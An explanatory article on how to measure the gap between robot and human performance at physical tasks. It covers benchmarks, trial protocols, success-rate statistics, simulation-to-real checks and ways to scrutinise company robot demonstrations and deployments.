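RLBench, which Stephen James and colleagues introduced in 2019, has 100 tasks for a single arm fixed to a table, such as closing a jar or putting something in a drawer. Most of the tasks are short, and software can generate as many clean demonstrations as a developer wants. Many of the leading methods only choose the gripper's next position, and a conventional planner works out how to move the arm there. Developers often report results on just 18 of the tasks.

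BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark from Stanford, comes closest to the sampling described above. Its designers chose its 1,000 activities after asking people what they would like a robot to do for them. The robot has to move around a whole simulated house, remember what it has done and leave every object in the right state. The benchmark's 2025 competition used 50 of the activities, including putting away Halloween decorations and making popcorn in a microwave.

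Task length alone could produce most of the difference. If a robot completes each short step 89.4% of the time and the steps are independent, it will complete a chain of 19 steps about 12% of the time (0.894¹⁹). Real steps aren't independent, and the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so the close match is partly luck. Still, both figures could describe robots with similar skill at each step.

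The 12.4% figure is more relevant to a claim about housework. RLBench is still useful for comparing methods, but the best policy scores 89% on it, which leaves little room to measure progress. Simulated tasks also can't have a baseline of people working by hand, because a person can only handle the objects through a controller.

| Instrument | Tasks | People measured | Best autonomous result |
|---|---|---|---|
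| NIST's baseline | Basic movement and handling, list not final | None so far | None so far |
| POMDAR | 18 hand tasks | Six people by hand | Not tested |
| RoboDojo, real | 18 two-armed tasks | Expert teleoperators, 100% | 12.8% |
| RoboDojo, simulated | 42 two-armed tasks | Expert teleoperators, 76% | 14.9% |
| RLBench | 100 short tabletop tasks | Nobody by hand | 89.4% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 1,000 household activities | Nobody by hand | 12.4% |

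### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson filmed himself doing 15 household tasks, which he called the Humanoid Olympic Games. The five events were doors, laundry, simple tools, work with the fingertips, and wet or greasy jobs, and each had a bronze, a silver and a gold task. Holson thought other robot competitions rewarded the wrong skills, and that people want robots that can do laundry and cook.

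He also chose tasks he believed were beyond the methods of the time. Robots then worked mostly from cameras, with simple grippers and no sense of touch. He told Scientific American that he looked for tasks that would force developers to go beyond this. Spreading peanut butter seemed to need a sense of force, and turning a sock inside out seemed to need a hand with several fingers.

Physical Intelligence answered about three and a half months later, on 22 December, with *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), which shows its robots doing ten of the tasks. They did the gold tasks in three events (going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan) and the silver tasks in the other two (the inside-out sock and picking up after a dog with a plastic bag). The robots also peeled an orange, but the company didn't count it because they needed a metal tool, which broke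 the rules. Scientific American credits the company with 11 tasks, probably because it includes the orange. Another company, Sunday Robotics, managed the bronze task of rolling up matched socks.

On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. Most tasks took them about four to ten times as long as a person, close to the 3 to 10 times that Epoch AI gives as typical for robots. The company collected less than nine hours of data for most tasks, and said it hadn't done everything it could to raise the success rate. It also used the same task data to train a model that had learned from text and images but had no broad training on robot data. That model never completed a task and averaged 9% progress, so the broad robot training made a large difference.

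These results are much better than RoboDojo's 12.8%, but they don't contradict it. Physical Intelligence used a newer model and had about eight hours of data for the sock, while RoboDojo allows about one hour per task. Its own engineers also set up the scenes and changed a few conditions. The robot picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson had shown a person handing it over, and some tasks used a robot that couldn't move around. The company doesn't expect a mobile base to make those tasks harder. That may be true of the arm movements, but a robot that drives up to the table also has to handle stopping in a slightly different place each time.

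The robot's body limited it on the two remaining gold tasks. One was to turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up, but the company's gripper is too wide to fit inside the sleeve. A human operator controlling the robot would fail too, so more training could not help. Operators must have succeeded at least some of the time on the ten tasks that worked, because their demonstrations were the training data. Control problems therefore probably account for much of the missing 48%.

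The Olympics has weaknesses as a measure. Holson picked the tasks himself as a challenge and a prediction, so the share of medals won doesn't correspond to a share of housework. He was the only person measured. He warns that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or another sock, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to need about ten times as much data. But an outsider chose the tasks before the company started work, so the company couldn't pick tasks to suit its robot, which is one of the main ways to make a robot look better than it is. The company also published a success rate that most advertisements would have left out.

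Robots completed nearly all of Holson's original tasks about 15 months sooner than he expected, so in January 2026 he published a harder set in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. The first tasks involve eggs. To earn bronze, a robot has to catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away, and to earn silver, it has to cook one sunny side up and put it on a plate. Holson points out that none of the earlier tasks required fast reactions. A robot that takes five times as long as a person can still wash a pan, but it would be too slow to catch an egg.

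### Comparing parts instead of tasks

Some researchers compare robots with people one component at a time, matching motors with muscles, cameras with eyes and metal links with bones. This method is attractive because engineers can measure a motor precisely on a bench, without choosing tasks or recruiting participants.

Robert Riener and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of this kind in *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?* (2023). Most of the artificial sensors they reviewed outperformed human senses, though the artificial ones were often slightly heavier and larger. Motors and hydraulics beat muscle on speed, endurance and power for their weight, not counting batteries and pumps. Yet whole robots did worse than people at most activities, used more energy to get around and fell far short of human dexterity. The 2026 sprint results have made part of this comparison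 out of date, but the finding about dexterity still holds.

Peak figures can mislead even for a single joint. A motor usually reaches its highest torque when it is barely turning and its highest speed under almost no load, so one whose data sheet matches a human knee on both figures may not deliver both at once. A person who stumbles on the stairs needs force and speed together, which is why the definition in *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* requires both in the same posture.

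RoboDojo shows why matching parts isn't enough. The operators and π0.5 used the same arms and grippers, but the operators succeeded in every attempt while π0.5 failed seven times out of eight. They differed in their choice of movements and their ability to correct them when something slipped.

Skill can also make up for missing hardware. Holson admits he was wrong about the need for force sensors and many-fingered hands, since Physical Intelligence managed with cameras and pincer grippers. A wrist camera can show a knife bending and the bread flattening under it, and the policy can learn to judge pressure from those images. Someone comparing components would have rated this robot as having no sense of touch and concluded that it couldn't spread peanut butter.

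Parts do matter when the body limits the robot, as with the gripper and the shirt sleeve. Component measurements are most useful after a teleoperation test has shown that the body is the problem and engineers need to find out which part to change. The best replacement may not resemble the human part. FedEx's chief executive, whose company wants robots to load and unload trucks, has suggested that the robots might need "a couple of elbows" on each arm.

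## Running the trials and calculating the gap

The people who run the trials can distort the result even when the tasks are well chosen and the human reference group has been measured. Even an honest evaluator who hopes the new policy will win may put the cup slightly closer, wait longer before giving up, or count a crooked plate as a success. In a small test, a few such decisions can change the outcome.

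### A protocol for the trials

Before the first trial, the tester should write scoring rules that define success, set the time limit and state when the evaluator must stop an attempt. The definition of success should be specific enough for anyone to check the verdict from a video, such as "sleeves inside, no edge more than 3 cm out of line, within four minutes" rather than "folds the shirt". The rules should also fix the number of trials, because a tester who can stop at any point may stop when the score looks good.

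The tester should then draw the shared starting positions at random from the range the claim covers, and run the policies in random order. Light changes during the day, grippers wear and evaluators get tired, so a policy that always ran last would face different conditions from one that always ran first.

Evaluators should not know which policy is running. This is easy to arrange when all the policies control the same robot, but not when a person does the task with bare hands, because evaluators can see the difference. For comparisons with people, a second evaluator can score photographs of the finished work without seeing who did it.

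The evaluator should log the time and reason for every intervention. An attempt that needed one counts as a failure in the autonomous success rate, but the robot can continue to show how it handles the later steps. The final report should cover all the trials, including those spoiled by a broken camera. The rules should list in advance any faults that justify repeating a trial.

### The Toyota study as a model

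The Toyota Research Institute followed most of this protocol when it compared a broadly trained model with single-task specialists in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. They trained the broad model, which they call a "large behaviour model", on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations.

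They grouped the real trials into bundles, each with its own starting position. The evaluator ran every policy once from that position, in random order and without knowing which policy was running, and put the objects back between runs. An unusually hard position therefore affected all the policies equally. Each policy got 50 real attempts at each task under each set of conditions, and 200 in simulation.

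The tasks ranged from turning a mug upright to coring and slicing an apple, which could take three minutes. During each run, evaluators answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs, some of them from earlier rounds of testing. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases, and with the answers to individual questions in 6.3%. Errors of that size hardly matter when policies succeed about half the time, but they are too large for testing whether a robot is 99% reliable.

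After extra training on each task, the broad model matched the specialists with a third to a fifth of the task data. For setting a breakfast table, it did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the specialist did with all of them. In simulation, it was significantly better than the specialists on three of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on ten of 16 when the researchers changed things like the lighting, textures and camera positions. Without the extra training, it was no better than the specialists overall, and sometimes worse.

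The study also shows that results for single tasks matter because they reveal failures that an average hides. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the adapted model succeeded only 33.5% of the time. In 89 of its 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting pose before time ran out.

Barreiros and colleagues disclosed that 104 simulated runs (0.2% of the total) were missing and that they had found an error in their data processing after the trials. Their intervals don't account for luck in training, which might make a policy do better or worse if they trained it again on the same data.

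A larger limitation for measuring the gap is that the study compared policies with each other and not with people. The researchers made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates of around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. They could have raised or lowered those rates by changing the starting positions, so the rates alone don't show how far the robots are from human ability.

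### How many trials are enough

Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, because their tests are too small for the effects they report. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that a typical paper runs fewer than 15 trials per task. If two policies both have a true success rate of 50% and each gets 15 trials, one will beat the other by three or more successes in about 36% of comparisons, an apparent lead of at least 20 percentage points.

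A common confidence interval for a success rate, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a robot succeeds in 13 of 25 trials, p is 0.52 and the interval runs from about 34% to 70%. The robot might fail two times in three, or succeed more than two times in three. More trials narrow the interval slowly.

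| Successes | Trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 25 | 34% to 70% |
| 26 | 50 | 39% to 65% |
| 52 | 100 | 42% to 62% |
| 208 | 400 | 47% to 57% |

Comparisons need even more trials because both rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of telling a 50% policy from a 60% one, a tester needs about 390 trials of each. With 50 trials of each, the true difference has to be about 27 points. (Giving both policies the same starting positions can reduce these numbers somewhat.)

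Proving high reliability takes many trials. If a robot's true success rate were 99%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. A tester therefore needs 299 trials without a failure to show at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence. If one trial fails, the total rises to 473. Showing 99.9% reliability takes 2,995 trials without a failure. At three minutes each, 299 attempts at slicing an apple would take about 15 hours and 299 apples, plus cleanup time.

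Those 299 trials must also cover the whole range of starting positions, or they show reliability only from the positions tested.

Human scores need intervals too. If 20 adults each try a task once and all succeed, the true human success rate could still be as low as about 86%, by the same calculation. A small human group can therefore make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

### Sharing trials between laboratories

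Researchers can run more trials by spreading them over many laboratories. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of evaluators at seven universities who all use the same type of robot arm. A central server sends an evaluator two policies, chosen at random from a pool of seven. The evaluator invents a task, arranges the scene and runs both policies from the same starting position without knowing the policies' names. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100 and chooses the one they preferred.

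The network made 612 such comparisons. To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 runs in all. The ranking from the paired comparisons was closer to the full results than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. This check favoured RoboArena, though, because the full results came from the same tasks as its comparisons, while the conventional test used its own tasks.

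Evaluators who choose their own tasks produce much more variety than one laboratory could, but those tasks are not a random sample of housework or any other domain. Letting evaluators choose also makes it hard to change one condition at a time. Atreya and colleagues haven't tested what would happen if some evaluators deliberately gave false scores. Such scores could become a problem if companies start to advertise their rankings.

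A ranking also can't show how far any policy is from human ability. In the standard method for turning paired comparisons into a ranking, the Bradley–Terry model, each policy has an ability score, and the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are their scores. Only the difference matters. If every policy's score rose by ten, the formula would predict exactly the same results. The top policy could therefore be nearly perfect or fail most of its attempts. RoboArena's version also allows for tasks of different difficulty, but it still learns from which policy evaluators preferred.

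Adding a person to the pool would help only if the person sometimes lost. If the person won every comparison, the best-fitting difference in ability would be infinite, and the ranking would show only that the robots were worse. The progress scores are more useful here because a person could do the same tasks and be scored too.

### Choosing the most informative trials

A tester can also save work by choosing the conditions likely to reveal the most. Liao and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with a robot arm that picked up a block, set a cup upright or put a block in a pot. They varied the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, the table's height and a camera's position. After excluding combinations the arm couldn't manage, they ran all 2,331 that remained, at about a minute each.

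The researchers then simulated a tester who could run only 100 trials per task. The tester chose the first 30 at random. After that, a statistical model predicted the robot's score in every untested combination and estimated how uncertain each prediction was, and the tester used both to choose the next trial. This method usually matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials.

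The saving might be smaller in practice. The researchers picked results from a finished set, so nobody had to move the camera and adjust the table each time the model chose a different combination. They also assumed the robot would do the same thing every time in the same conditions. That seemed roughly true of their robot, but a less consistent one would need repeated trials.

Active selection is best for finding where a robot fails. It is less suitable for measuring a simple success rate, because the trials are not a random sample. If the model selects many positions near the edge of the table, the raw average will overrepresent the edge. The tester has to report the model's estimate for all conditions instead, and should check it against a separate set of random trials.

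### Checking a simulator against real robots

Simulated trials are cheap, but their scores are useful only if they predict how a real robot performs. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (September 2026) describes a benchmark of 44 simulated tasks designed to make such predictions. The company matched the appearance and physics of its simulated robots to real ones, and adjusted the controls until a simulated arm and a real arm given the same commands ended up within millimetres of each other. The company reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores.

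That is a fairly strong correlation. Squaring it gives about 0.71, so simulated scores account for roughly 71% of the variation in real ones. But X Square Robot used a model trained only on real data, and the correlation may not hold for policies trained on the benchmark's simulated demonstrations. The company also did most of its experiments on robots it developed, so a check by another laboratory would be valuable.

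Correlation between simulated and real scores doesn't show that they are at the same level. If a robot did exactly half as well in reality as in simulation on every task, the correlation would still be 1. The best policy on X2Real succeeded in 53.9% of attempts in familiar conditions and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. The drop is a useful warning about transfer, but 34.3% can't be taken as a real robot's success rate.

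Simulation can also underestimate real success rates, as it did for two tasks in the Toyota study. In the mug task, this was probably because the simulator's time limit cut off attempts that a human evaluator would have allowed to continue. When the researchers applied the same limit to the real runs, the success rate fell to a similar level. They could not explain the discrepancy in the other task, which involved moving a kiwi fruit. Simulation is therefore best for screening many policies and conditions, with real trials used to measure the gap itself.

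### Partial progress and quality of movement

A success rate counts a robot that drops the last spoon and one that never moves as equal failures, while partial-progress scores distinguish between them. Toyota's evaluators divided each long task into milestones and calculated the share the robot reached. They found that robots trained specifically for some of the hardest tasks still completed parts of them, even though they almost never finished.

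Researchers choose how to space the points on such a scale. Liao and colleagues gave up to six points for putting a block in a pot, with half a point for each stage. A robot that lifted the lid and dropped it beside the pot got 2.5 points, or 42% of the maximum, without touching the block. Progress scores should therefore appear beside the success rate and never replace it.

Quality of movement is harder to score. In 11% of RoboArena's comparisons, the evaluator's preference didn't match the progress scores. Some evaluators preferred one of two policies with equal scores, and others preferred the one with the lower score. In one case, both policies put a cup on the table, but one then kept grabbing it. In another, both completed the task, but one was sluggish.

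Preferences like these capture real differences but depend on taste. A tester can directly count some of their causes, such as failed grasps, drops, collisions and unnecessary movements, for both robots and people. Smoothness deserves less weight, since a jerky robot that breaks nothing may still wash dishes well.

### Time per success

The simplest measure of the gap is a human-normalised score, which is the robot's result divided by the human group's result on the same task. If a robot succeeds in 52% of its attempts and people succeed in 98%, the robot's score is 0.53. The score becomes misleading near the top of the scale. A robot that succeeds in 99% of its attempts scores 0.99 against people who succeed in 99.9%, yet it fails ten times as often. The ratio of failure rates is more informative for reliable robots.

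Speed and reliability can be combined into the average time per success:

Time per success = time per attempt ÷ success rate

This works because a robot with success rate p needs 1/p attempts on average for each success. For Physical Intelligence's robots, with their 52% success rate and an attempt time of, say, five times a person's, the result is 5 ÷ 0.52, or 9.6 times human time per success. (If people fail too, their time needs the same adjustment.)

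The formula assumes that failures take as long as successes and that resets take no time, but in a home they usually do. Suppose a person can do a chore in one minute and needs two minutes to clear up after the robot fails. At a 52% success rate, the robot fails 0.92 times for each success, so the person spends about 1.8 minutes clearing up for every chore the robot completes. They would save time by doing the chore themselves. Some failures, such as a broken wine glass, can't be reset.

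Slowness matters less when a robot can work long hours unattended and the work has no deadline, such as laundry that can be done overnight. A robot that takes five times as long as a person but works 20 hours a day does four hours' worth of human work, or half an eight-hour shift, so two of them could match one worker. Comparing speed alone would undervalue such a robot.

However, the argument depends on reliability. At 9.6 times human time per success, a robot does only about two hours of human work in those 20 hours, even if resets aren't counted. If each failure stops the robot until someone comes to help, a robot with a 52% success rate will stop on average at its second attempt and wait until morning. It would need a 99.9% success rate to have a 90% chance of completing 100 attempts overnight without a failure. Long hours also don't help with tasks that can't wait, such as helping someone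 out of a chair.

### Why long jobs are harder

Small error rates add up over a long job, as with Skild's per-step scores. A robot that completes each step 95% of the time finishes a 10-step job in about 60% of attempts (0.95¹⁰) and a 20-step job in about 36% (0.95²⁰). To finish a 20-step job 95% of the time, it must complete each step about 99.7% of the time (0.95^(1/20)).

These figures assume that the steps are independent and that one failure ruins the job. People also make mistakes on long jobs, but they usually notice and try again. If the robot could retry each step once, its chance of failing a step would fall from 5% to 0.05², or 0.25%, and its chance of completing all 20 steps would rise from 36% to about 95%. Learning to recover from errors could therefore help as much as a large improvement in basic skill. Retrying works only if the robot detects the mistake and can still undo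 it, so it would help with a dropped sock but not with a cracked egg.

Testers should have the robot do whole jobs without help, instead of multiplying its success rates on separate steps. Multiplying can overestimate its success on the whole job, because a sloppy early step makes later ones harder.

### Reporting a profile

The tester should report the results as a profile, with separate figures for reliability, speed, transfer, task length and the amount of training needed. A profile for a robot that does kitchen chores might look like this:

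| Measure (invented numbers) | People | Robot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on familiar chores | 2% | 10% | 5 times as many |
| Time per success | 2 minutes | 11 minutes | 5.5 times as long |
| Success in an unfamiliar kitchen | 97% | 45% | 52 points |
| Longest job completed 80% of the time, in human working time | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 12 times shorter |
| Demonstrations needed for a new chore | 2 | 50 | 25 times as many |

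Which lines matter most depends on where the robot will be used. A factory that repeats one short task could ignore the last three lines and might find the robot useful already. A household would care most about the unfamiliar kitchen, where the robot fails more often than it succeeds. Each figure should come with its interval and the number of trials.

Averaging scores across tasks can hide the tasks a robot can't do. Suppose a robot sorts parcels three times as fast as a person but can't load a dishwasher or fold a shirt at all. Its human-normalised scores are 3, 0 and 0, so its average is 1, which would make it "human-level". Capping each score at 1 lowers the average to 0.33, but a robot that did all three jobs at a third of human speed would get the same average. If a buyer needs one figure, the lowest score is safer than the average because it shows whether the robot would fail at something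 the job requires.

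## Checking company demonstrations and deployments

Companies rarely publish a profile like this, and most public evidence about robots is video that their makers filmed, edited and released. Six checks cover most of the ways a demonstration can mislead: whether the robot was autonomous, whether the company cut or sped up the video, how many attempts it made, whether the objects and room were in the training data, who reset the scene, and who counted the successes. Autonomy is the first check because if a person was steering the robot, the other answers reflect that person's skill as much as the robot's.

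### Who controlled the robot

A live demonstration can be as misleading as an edited video. Understanding AI recounts that when Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks in October 2024, chief executive Elon Musk told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video" and would walk among them. According to Dir.bg's *Figure отговори на критиките на Мъск с 41-секунден тест на хуманоиден робот* (2026), Tesla didn't explain during the event that remote operators controlled some of the robots' actions.

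1X was open about the same practice. In October 2025, it began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press trial in which NEO needed more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled every movement. Since a person was making the decisions, much of the slowness probably came from the robot's body or the remote link, so a better policy might not remove it.

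1X sells this remote help as a feature called Expert Mode. If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can book a session in which an employee steers it. The robot has rings of light in place of ears, and they change colour while the employee is connected. Other companies could easily put a similar signal in their videos.

A video alone can't prove that nobody is controlling a robot remotely. Figure, a Californian humanoid-robot company, denies that anyone controlled its robots during a long parcel-sorting run in May 2026. Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* quotes its chief executive, Brett Adcock, as saying that every action came from the company's neural network, Helix-02. Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026) reports that the network runs entirely on the robot's own computers. If so, an outsider could easily test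 the claim by switching off the robot's wireless connection and watching whether it keeps working.

### Editing and speed

Cuts in a video can remove pauses and failures, and faster playback makes a slow robot look quick. Rivière and Denain found that companies often sped up videos of robots tidying bedrooms, by up to ten times. In Skild's video of a robot putting earphones into their case, the playback speed varied, so Rivière and Denain could only estimate that the robot was at least three times slower than a person.

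About a year before the May run, Figure avoided both problems by releasing an uncut, hour-long video of a humanoid sorting parcels. The robot had to turn each parcel so that a scanner could read its barcode from below. Rivière and Denain cite the company's claim of a success rate of about 95% and judge the robot to be roughly four times slower than an average worker.

The gap appears much smaller in Figure's own numbers. *Scaling Helix* gives an average of 4.05 seconds per parcel, and Adcock says people take about three, so the robot would need only about a third more time. The robot would be four times slower only if a worker handled a parcel every second. Neither estimate comes with timings of workers at the same conveyor, which would show the actual gap.

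The company's summary also lists its best speed, 4.05 seconds, alongside its best success rate, about 95%, but these came from different versions of the network. The version that turned 94.4% of parcels correctly took 4.31 seconds, and the one that took 4.05 seconds had an accuracy "above 92%". The difference is small here, but a company could use the same method to hide a large loss of accuracy at high speed.

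By May 2026, the robots were faster. Figure broadcast them live, and Money.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи вече са на пълно работно време в склад* reports that they handled 230 parcels in the first ten minutes, or one every 2.6 seconds. The total in techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* works out to one every 2.9 seconds. On 17 May, the company had a robot compete with an intern for ten hours. According to Imperatrice (2026), in *C’est la dernière fois qu’un humain gagnera*, the intern won by 192 parcels, a lead of about 1.6% at three seconds a parcel.

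The estimate that robots are four times slower than people is therefore out of date for this task. But one intern is a very small sample, and an experienced parcel sorter might have won by much more.

### Attempts and failures

In November 2026, Musk said that many demonstrations of humanoids were staged. He said, for example, that a robot told to pick up an apple would fail if somebody moved the table. On 23 November, Adcock posted a 41-second video in which Figure's robot picks up an apple, puts it back, and finds it again after a person moves the table.

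The video shows that the robot can do the task in Musk's example at least once, but not how often it fails. Playtech's *Un robot umanoid de la Figure AI răspunde provocării lui Elon Musk* (2026) adds that one company video is not independent verification.

Figure had published much stronger evidence in September, when it tested its newer network, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. The 95% interval is about 52% to 61%, though it should be somewhat wider because attempts in the same home are likely to have similar results.

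Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) sets out the scoring rules, which Figure fixed before the test:

| Chore | Condition for success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | One minute per toy |
| Folding towels | Four corners within about an inch of each other | Three minutes per towel |
| Making a bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third, with the duvet smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

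The robot got no credit for a partly finished chore, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety. This is one of the best tests of housework so far, except that the company organised it. However, the time limits are generous, allowing a robot 15 minutes to pick up 15 toys, which most adults could do in a minute or two. Figure also adapted its base network separately to each chore, and no human group did the same chores for comparison.

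### Familiar rooms and objects

Robots do much better in places they have trained in. Physical Intelligence says that even impressive demonstrations typically rely on a specific environment, often with training data from the test scene or a very similar one. Figure's earlier network, Helix 02, could unload a dishwasher but needed data from the rooms where the robot would work.

According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model can fold 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home. The company also reports success rates of 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans, but these rates may not apply to new homes. For tidying, the company tested more directly how much performance drops in unfamiliar homes. It compared its earlier π0.5 model, trained on data from about 104 other homes, with a model trained in the test homes themselves, and π0.5 came close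 to the same performance.

Companies often call such tests *zero-shot*, meaning that the robot had no training on the particular case. It may still have practiced the same task in other places. Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains that Helix 2.5 had never encountered the 30 homes or the test objects, but had trained on all three chores elsewhere. An AI model checked, with human review, that none of the objects appeared in the training data for those chores.

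Figure also tested where the transfer came from by training a second network on the same chores without Index, its large collection of videos of people's everyday activities. That network succeeded in 9% of attempts (Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, gives 8.3%), so most of the transfer came from broad training. Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, so it almost certainly includes similar beds and towels. Training a robot on such videos is legitimate, but it means "never seen before" describes the particular objects rather than the kinds of object.

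### Resets and counting

During Figure's parcel run, the conveyor carried each parcel back to the chute it had come from, so the test could continue for days without anyone bringing more. However, this meant the robots kept handling the same parcels, while a real depot constantly receives new ones. A parcel that left the wrong way up also came back to the robots, whereas in a depot somebody would have to find it.

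The group ran continuously, but no single robot did. Robots swapped places when their batteries ran low, and a faulty one could leave for maintenance while another took over. Fox News also reports that a stuck robot could trigger an automatic reset. These abilities are useful in a warehouse, but the 64-hour total doesn't show how long one robot can work or how many resets and repairs the group needed.

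The totals don't show how many parcels the robots handled correctly either. Fox News says the robots completed their first eight hours without a reported failure, but viewers could see one robot let a box pass early in the broadcast without turning it properly, and the robots sometimes dropped plastic bags. "Failure" evidently meant that the line stopped, so the 80,000 figure is best read as a count of all parcels handled, including those handled incorrectly.

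eWeek's *Figure AI’s Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages* points out that the demonstration came from Figure and was not an independent audit. Still, the company deserves credit for broadcasting it live, because anybody could have picked a few hours at random and counted the errors.

Outside evaluators can be unreliable too. In the newsletter It Can Think, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered to evaluate policies for RoboArena, the shared testing network, often didn't complete all their assigned evaluations. An evaluator who can stop halfway could drop the comparisons that are going badly for a favourite policy. The organisers should publish how many evaluations each team started and finished.

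No outside laboratory appears to have repeated the Helix 2.5 test since September. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes the results as company figures without independent peer review. Figure's scorers worked blind, but an outside test would show whether the 56% result holds in homes that Figure didn't choose.

### Epoch AI's ratings

Even honest demonstrations are hard to compare because each company chooses its own version of a task. In their February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain therefore wrote a fixed definition of each of 14 industrial, household and navigation tasks. They then looked for the robot of any shape that did each task best, excluding robots that followed a script or had a remote operator.

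For each task, they collected evidence on reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, operating limits, and transfer to new places and objects. They then put the task into one of five categories.

| Category | What robots have shown |
|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints |
| Validated in lab | Most of the task, fairly reliably, in controlled settings |
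| Pilot deployment | Real use in a few places or for limited purposes |
| Production deployment | Commercial use that is economically worthwhile and meets safety and quality standards |

Assembling flat-pack furniture is at the early research stage. The robot must assemble something like an IKEA dressing table that it hasn't trained on, in no more than four times the average person's time, and the result must be sturdy enough for normal use. In the closest attempt, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley holds planks in position for a simple shelf. It handles only one type of plank, a person does all the screwing, and the last plank has special handles for the robot to grip. Rivière and Denain could see these limits in the demonstration, so this rating depends little on anyone's claims.

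Basic laundry is validated in the lab. The task covers T-shirts, towels, trousers, sheets and similar items, and the robot may take up to ten times as long as a person. Physical Intelligence and the startup DYNA Robotics have both folded such items fairly reliably, but the companies reported the success rates themselves. Some garments exceed this time limit. An inside-out T-shirt takes a robot about 20 times as long as a person.

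Warehouse picking has reached production. Examples include Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm that picks and stores items, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from containers. A picking robot must move objects of very different weight and fragility with more than 99% reliability, and handle a bag of crisps more gently than a cardboard box. The reliability figure, "over 99%, possibly 99.9%", comes from interviews with roboticists, not published trials. A robot that is 99% reliable fails ten times as often as one that is 99.9% reliable.

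The method's main strength is that an impressive video can't raise a rating unless it shows the task as defined. For example, the Chinese battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. Rivière and Denain still rate cable work as "significant limits in lab" because their task is to connect cables inside a cramped computer case.

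The ratings also depend heavily on definitions. Rivière and Denain acknowledge that robots have demonstrated more of the cooking task than of furniture assembly, but both are at the early research stage because the cooking task also requires learning new recipes. The top two categories measure commercial use as well as skill, so an expensive robot could match people at a task and still be rated below a cheaper, clumsier one. The ratings describe the field rather than any single machine, because a different robot can be best at each task.

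### What deployments can show

A deployment can show whether a robot keeps working for months, which a demonstration can't. Some faults appear only after long use. For example, a test of a few hundred trials would not have found the fault that made a few of Agility Robotics' humanoids start falling over when they crouched. The robots worked normally if they stood up again. The company's chief technology officer told Understanding AI that a circuit board had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable.

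According to Rivière and Denain, DYNA has the strongest evidence of sustained work on cloth. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without interventions and with a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. The company puts the robot's speed at roughly 60% of a person's. That is hard to reconcile with the total, because the robot averaged about 102 seconds per napkin, which would mean a person needs about a minute to fold one. The fold may have been elaborate, or the 60% figure may leave out part of the cycle.

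Twenty-four hours without an intervention is also limited evidence that a robot rarely needs help. If interventions happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in 24 hours is e^(−24λ). That chance falls to 5% when λ is about 0.125, so the robot could still need help as often as once every eight hours. To show with 95% confidence that its robot needs help less than once every 100 hours, a company has to run it for about 300 hours without an intervention.

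Over three months of commercial work, DYNA's system folded more than 200,000 towels for ten clients, and 99% passed the quality standard. This is good evidence that robots can fold towels commercially, although about 2,000 towels failed. Towels and napkins are simple and uniform, so the result is only weak evidence that the system could fold a family's laundry. The acceptance rate also doesn't measure how often a person had to help the robot.

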